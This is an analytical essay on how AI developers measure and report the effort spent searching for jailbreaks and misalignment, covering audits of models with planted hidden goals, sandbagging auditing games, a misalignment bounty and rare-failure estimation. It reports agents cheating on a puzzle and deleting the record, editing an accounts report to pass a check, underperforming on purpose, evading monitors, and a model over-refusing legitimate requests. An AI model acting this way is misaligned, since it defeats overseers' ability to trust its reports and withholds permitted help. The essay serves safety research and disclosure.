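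But the extra minutes don't show that the filter failed less often in ordinary use. Its miss rate might have halved or stayed the same, and a count of two or three is too small to tell which. The failures the contractors found also tended to be borderline cases. When the researchers attacked the filter with other strategies, they found more blatant ones, so the contractors' times probably overstate how hard it was to break.

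### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers have planted flaws in models to see how often an audit finds them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, then asked several teams to find out what was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without the data failed, and an outside auditor of a commercial model usually wouldn't have it either.

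In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that inspect activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tool.

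The results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With the chat interface, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17. When the agent could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified deference in 41 runs and concern for animals in only 37. An auditor who must choose a tool without knowing what she is looking for can't count on either tool's best result.

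The training method mattered too. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after stronger training in concealment. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so it is unclear which detection rate would apply to it.

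The rates also make auditing look easier than it would be in practice. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the agent could never wrongly flag a model without one. An auditor who ran the agent ten times on a real model would have up to 100 guesses to check without an answer key.

### Deliberate underperformance

False accusations, which AuditBench leaves out, were a large part of the problem in an experiment described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The experiment studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do during a test. If a model sandbags, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

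A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, performing worse than they could unless the input contained a password. It also gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

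At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, those 240 hours would cost $48,000, yet the blue team did worse than someone tossing a coin for each model. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Real sandbaggers might also be easier to catch, because the red team trained these models specifically to deceive. But the result shows that a skilled team can work for many hours and still be confident in a wrong answer.

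Removing sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it recovered its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what its model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to sandbag unless given a password may recover more easily than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

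AISI also looked for sandbagging that nobody had planted. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case in which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

Sandbagging happens during tests, so test transcripts are the right place to look for it, which isn't true of most misaligned behaviour. If the transcripts were a random sample and the monitor caught every case, the rule of three would put the rate of explicit sandbagging reasoning below about 0.11 percent of transcripts. If the monitor caught only half, the limit would be about 0.22 percent. Neither figure covers a model that deliberately underperforms without writing down its intention, and AISI acknowledges that its monitor might miss some forms of sandbagging.

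AISI's result also dates from 2025. In 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being caught when pushed to evade monitoring. This shows only that Astra can do so when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, the same search of Astra's transcripts would be weaker evidence, because a model that can hide its reasoning could pass whether or not it was sandbagging.

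### A bounty for misbehaviour

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, also paid the public to find misaligned behaviour, through a bounty that ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounty received 295 submissions and paid for nine, with awards of $250 to $1,000 totalling $3,750.

The top award went to an entry in which an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 was told to solve a puzzle by working out every move itself. The agent instead wrote a program that generated all 255 moves. When the game recorded that it had cheated, the agent tried to delete the record. In another winning entry, an agent checking a company's accounts lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction and edited the report so that it would pass a check.

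In Schechter's terms, the awards give an upper bound on the price of one striking example of misbehaviour. They don't show how often the agent would misbehave in ordinary work, because entrants could keep rewriting a scenario until the agent did something wrong, and Palisade didn't try variations of the winning prompts. One $500 award went to a scenario in which a scripted character pressed the agent to release it.

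The judges also wanted examples that were new, easy to explain and likely to spread online. A common but dull failure would have won nothing, so the 286 rejected entries aren't evidence that the agent was safe. A bounty meant to measure risk would need a different rule, such as paying for any harmful behaviour that occurs in at least one run in 100 on tasks copied from real use.

### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

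Some researchers try to estimate the chance of a rare failure directly. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from queries that came close to succeeding. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two other ways to estimate the chance that a small language model would produce a particular word or word fragment. The chances they tried to estimate were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

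One approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws n inputs from an altered mix. If p(x) is the chance of an input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its chance in the altered mix, then

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the inputs that fail.

Suppose the model fails whenever a certain rare phrase appears, which happens in one ordinary input in 100 million. The tester makes the phrase appear in one input in 100 and sees ten failures in 1,000 trials. Because the phrase is now a million times more common than usual, she gives each failure a weight of one in a million. Her estimate is then one in 100 million, which is correct. At a cent per trial she has spent $10, compared with $1 million to find a single failure by random search. But she first has to discover which phrases to make more common, which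 takes ordinary red-teaming. If that search finds nothing, the estimate is zero.

The other approach uses the model's activations and doesn't need an input that makes the model fail. In one version, researchers run the model on a set of inputs, split the activations from each into two parts, and treat the parts as independent. They then pair every first part with every second part and count how many combinations would produce the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.

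Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against the true rates, which they found by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. They still thought the other approach was worth pursuing because some failures are impossible to find even though their probability is easy to estimate. They give the example of a program that scrambles its input into one of 2²⁵⁶ codes. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the chance that a random input produces it is clearly about one in 2²⁵⁶.

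*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, searching for inputs often yields an estimate of zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For instance, a failure with a chance of one in 100 million can become eight steps with a chance of one in ten each. At 1,000 samples per step, the estimate would need only 8,000 samples. The method draws these samples from an approximation of the model's activations, so its estimates can be wrong if the approximation is poor.

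Their method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the method that overestimates could do better. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore reasonably choose the method that overestimates, even though it is less accurate.

These experiments used models with one to four layers, far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and counted a single word or fragment as the failure. A plan that a misaligned agent carries out over several hours would be much harder to define, and its probability would be harder still to estimate. The input mix also has to include the situations that matter. Wu and Hilton suggest using a mix wide enough to give every possible real-world input some chance of appearing, so that a model that misbehaves only outside tests would still have a failure rate above zero.

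Even this would not expose the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid with rigged random numbers. An efficient method that gave a higher estimate for the backdoored network than for an honest one would detect the backdoor, which their proof shows is impossible if its cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Claims that effort can support

Measurements of the effort needed to find a failure can support some claims about misalignment, but only if the developer also reports what the testers were looking for and whether the model could have recognised the tests.

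| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can misbehave in this way | One reproducible example, at any price | How often it happens in use |
| The model fails on fewer than 3 in n tasks | n tasks sampled from real use, with no failures and a test that the model can't recognise | Rarer failures, and tasks unlike those in the sample |
| Failures are harder to find than in the last version | The same testers need longer on the new version | Whether failures are also rarer in use |
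| The model probably has no hidden behaviour of a given kind | An audit that finds nothing and usually detects planted examples of that kind | Other kinds of behaviour, and better concealment |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No amount of failed searching | |

Stating the cost of finding a failure does not improve any of these claims. Knowing that a failure costs $1 million to find may reassure a bank worried about thieves, but for misalignment the developer should convert that cost into the expected number of failures a day, which was ten in the earlier example.

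Real use also exposes some failures at no extra cost. If the developer in that example checked a random 1 percent of inputs, it would find a failure about every ten days, provided its monitor recognised the failure. OpenAI goes further with Astra and monitors all use in which the model operates tools. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so a developer also has to measure how much its monitor misses, for example by planting failures in the traffic. For a failure too serious to happen even once, monitoring helps only if it can stop the action before it does any harm.

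## Is reporting failed search effort more honest than reporting no findings?

A company can truthfully write "Our testers found no universal jailbreak" after twenty minutes of work or after 2,000 hours. Readers who don't know how long the testers worked may conclude that no universal jailbreak exists. If the company adds the hours, the testers' skills and the date, readers can judge for themselves how much the result means. In that sense the longer report is more honest, as long as the company has counted fairly.

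"We spent 2,000 hours and found nothing" is a record of what a company did, which somebody could check, while "Our product costs more than $400,000 to break" is an inference about every possible attacker. FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, for example, depended heavily on the price it assumed for a request and on the attacks it left out. A company can be honest about its effort and still draw a bad inference from it, so it should publish the effort even if it also publishes a bound.

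### What readers gain

Suppose two companies both report finding no jailbreaks, one after 20 hours of searching and the other after 2,000. A reader can see that the second company searched a hundred times as long, even without knowing how long a jailbreak usually takes to find.

Readers can also lower an old effort figure when tools improve, which they can't do with a bare "no findings." If a new tool lets testers do the same work ten times as fast, the 2,000 hours equal only 200 hours with the tool. By the e/3 rule, the lower bound on the average time to find a jailbreak then falls from about 667 hours to 67.

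Companies that stay silent also come under pressure to publish. Suppose four companies have searched for 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, and customers assume that a silent company has done an average amount. The company with 5,000 hours publishes because it is above average. The remaining three average 370 hours, so the company with 1,000 publishes, and then the one with 100 does for the same reason. Customers can infer that the last company has hardly searched. But this works only if customers care about the reported hours and can trust them.

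### Objections and replies

A company can easily inflate its search hours by counting meetings and idle scripts, or by paying ten people to repeat one another's attempts. Even an honest total depends on what the company decides to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts one measured portion of the automated search for jailbreaks at about 200,000 GPU hours, converted to hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. This counts only the computing Astra used to answer, not the computing used by the models that helped write the attacks, so it understates the effort. The same method would make a model that reasons at length look more thoroughly tested, because each answer takes more computing.

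This is less than a third of the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but that doesn't mean Astra received proportionally less testing. The Astra figure is partial, and OpenAI believes its newer attack programs achieve more with the same computing.

Publishing several measures makes padding harder to hide. A company that claims 2,000 hours and 3,000 queries has to explain why its testers averaged 40 minutes per query. An outside body can also check the logs. These checks matter because companies have faked tests before. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests. An inflated number that nobody checks can be worse than no number, since it may convince readers who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

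Less skilled testers are also cheaper. With $10,000, a company can buy 50 hours from an expert at $200 an hour or 333 hours from novices at $30. Suppose an expert would need 40 hours on average to find a certain flaw and a novice 2,000. The expert then has a 71 percent chance of finding it, and the novices together have a 15 percent chance. Measured in hours, the novices' search is more than six times as large, but if it finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent. Reporting dollars instead of hours doesn't reveal the difference, because both searches cost the same.

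The company can fix this by reporting how good its testers are, preferably by measuring it. It can first have them attack an old version that has a known jailbreak. If they can't find a flaw that others found in 50 hours, their failure to break the new version is weak evidence that it is secure.

A large number may also reassure readers about the wrong failure. Five thousand hours spent trying to get a model to help with biological weapons provide no evidence about hidden instructions in emails. If testers split 5,000 hours evenly among 50 kinds of failure, each got only 100. A report of no findings has the same weakness, as the Astra card shows. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets, which the models were not supposed to touch, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in 55.4 percent of attempts and Astra in none. Six days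 after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. A company can largely avoid this confusion by naming the failure it looked for before it gives any number.

Publishing the cost of breaking each system might direct attackers to the weakest one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names Grok 4.5 as the cheapest of four models to break and reports how little that cost. However, an attacker who had not seen the ranking but had a toolkit like FAR.AI's could have spent $100 on each model, $400 in all, and had about an 80 percent chance of breaking Grok. The ranking saves that attacker a few hundred dollars, but without it customers would not know which model to avoid.

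Publishing is more dangerous when a system takes little effort to break and its maker can't fix it quickly, so a delay is reasonable in that case. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Reporting how much effort a failed search took is less useful to attackers, because they mainly learn where not to start.

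The hardest objection to answer is that companies will try to improve whatever number people judge them by. They could rehire testers whose methods they have already blocked, or run several searches and publish only the most flattering. If each search has a 30 percent chance of finding nothing, a company that runs five has an 83 percent chance of at least one clean result to publish.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, would have developers state whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of unreported tests. It also suggests cryptographic commitments, in which a company could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan before starting, so that anyone could later check that the plan it released was the original one. But a fingerprint doesn't reveal searches for which the company never published a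 plan.

Companies can game both kinds of report, but reporting search effort gives them a better incentive. The easiest way to report zero findings is not to look, whereas a company that wants to report a large search has to pay for one or lie.

### Three ways to publish a result

Companies and evaluators already publish results in forms that readers can't easily compare. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of hacking-related jailbreaks (95 percent interval 88.4 to 94.4), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent (53.9 to 64.1). The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the gap, but how OpenAI chose the jailbreaks might explain part of it.

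Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated. Researchers collect attacks that beat the older model and try them on both. The older model refuses none of them and the newer one refuses 90 percent, although the two are equally strong. OpenAI's set has a milder form of this bias. AI attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI cautions that readers should expect low scores for those models.

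Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not have earned its whole score by learning the patterns of the attackers it trained against. But the test ran without the filters that protect the finished product, and a model can also score higher on it by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5 percent of the hacking jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

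| Published form | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on fixed attacks | 91.5% for Astra, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra resists these attacks better | How much work a new attack would take |
| Expert time to a break | Ten minutes for one model, over seven hours for another (AISI) | An expert can break the model in that time | Whether another method would be faster |
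| Dollar lower bound | More than $14,200 for two models (FAR.AI) | Random combinations of known techniques rarely work | The cost to a skilled attacker who adapts |

Expert time is the closest of the three to Schechter's measure, because someone spent the time and got in. But it requires the experts to succeed. If they fail, the evaluator has only a record of the search, and its usefulness depends on how much of it the evaluator publishes.

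*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs after a bypass, and how often it refuses harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since safeguards may differ between customers.

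### What the Astra card reveals about effort

The full Astra card goes beyond the refusal rate. In it, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to ensure that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort" to discover one. This goal concerns the effort needed to break the model, but it doesn't include a figure.

OpenAI reports that its own search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and that it took steps to block them. The card gives a partial total of 200,000 GPU hours for automated testing but not the number of jailbreaks found, so readers can't work out the GPU hours per jailbreak. Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a gain in forbidden help without too much loss of ability.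 Readers get the number of findings for that search but not the number of testers, their hours or what OpenAI paid them.

Each account omits information that the other includes. If OpenAI had written that the four firms spent a total of 1,200 hours, readers could have inferred that similar testers would need at least 400 hours on average to find a failure. If the firms had spent only 60 hours, that lower bound would have been 20 hours.

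The card does describe the testers' access, which was generous. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and many of OpenAI's own testers could read the model's private reasoning. Both make their failed attempts stronger evidence of security than those of an outsider using the ordinary product. The firms also had experience from testing earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI may already have blocked their favourite methods.

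### What disclosure rules ask for

The STREAM standard comes closest to requiring an effort figure. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, mainly for question sets that test a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. A model may refuse questions it could answer, so a low score can reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. For full credit, a developer must describe how hard its testers tried to get past the safeguards, for instance by giving the time they spent, or explain why they didn't try.

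In the standard's sample text, a fictional red team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks looking for ways around the safeguards. The safety team then spends another 12 hours on one test on which the model often refused. The 12-hour figure serves a different purpose, which is to show that the developer tried hard enough to expose a dangerous ability. But the reasoning is the same, because a low score after ten minutes of trying is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

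STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming, so it wouldn't require OpenAI to publish the four firms' hours. It also grades reporting rather than testing, so a developer could get full credit for describing a weak test well, although readers could then see that the test was weak.

Developers' reports still leave out details even about the tests that STREAM covers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none gave full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three came out before STREAM did, so the grades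 show what developers disclosed unprompted.

The same comparison shows why such details matter. On a virology test in which models picked one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, suggesting no progress. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of Reed and colleagues can see that the easier format may have reached its ceiling.

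The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, is much broader. Georgetown University's research centre CSET called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test leading models. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers who sign must report a model's most serious risks and the measures against them to the EU's AI Office before releasing the model.

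Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that the Code highlights red-teaming and requires evaluations to be reproducible and transparent. Nobody can reproduce a red team's search without knowing how long it lasted, who the testers were and what access they had, so a regulator could reasonably ask for those facts. But neither summary lists hours or spending among the things a developer must report, and the report goes to the regulator rather than to customers. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the signatories also acknowledge that finding the best methods for ensuring safety is still an evolving challenge, which is a fair reason not to write a single measure of effort into a rule.

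For now, customers mostly see what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic has reported the hours testers spent on its bounties and OpenAI has reported partial computing totals, but readers can't compare the two because there is no common reporting format.

### A model statement

A useful statement could fit on half a page, like the one below for an invented chatbot, Larch 2. It lists the experts' hours separately from the students' so that a reader who trusts only the experts can recalculate the bound. Counting only the experts' 320 hours and dividing by three lowers the bound from 200 hours to about 107. Readers can also compare the result with the testers' record on the previous version, which withstood about one-thirteenth as many hours.

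| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Failure sought | One jailbreak that gets useful answers to at least eight of ten questions about chemical weapons |
| Testers | Four professional jailbreakers and eight chemistry students, who had earlier needed 45 hours between them to find a known jailbreak in Larch 1 |
| Hours | 600, of which the professionals worked 320 and the students 280, from time sheets that an outside auditor compared with the logs |
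| Queries | 90,000, of which scripts sent 70,000 |
| Spending | $72,400 in pay, at $200 an hour for professionals and $30 for students, and $6,000 for computing |
| Access | The version customers use, with all filters on; testers had a description of the filters, saw which one blocked each query and faced no account bans |
| Methods excluded | Theft of the model's weights, use of stolen accounts, and automated attacks that need more than 10,000 queries |
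| Findings | No jailbreak met the standard; the best got useful answers to five questions, and the company has since blocked it |
| Other searches | One, in March 2026, on an earlier version: 150 hours and two universal jailbreaks, both now blocked |
| Claim | Similar testers using these methods would need at least 200 hours on average (95 percent confidence); no claim about more skilled attackers |
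| Date | 1 to 19 September 2026; the company will repeat the search by March 2027, or sooner if someone publishes a new method of attack |
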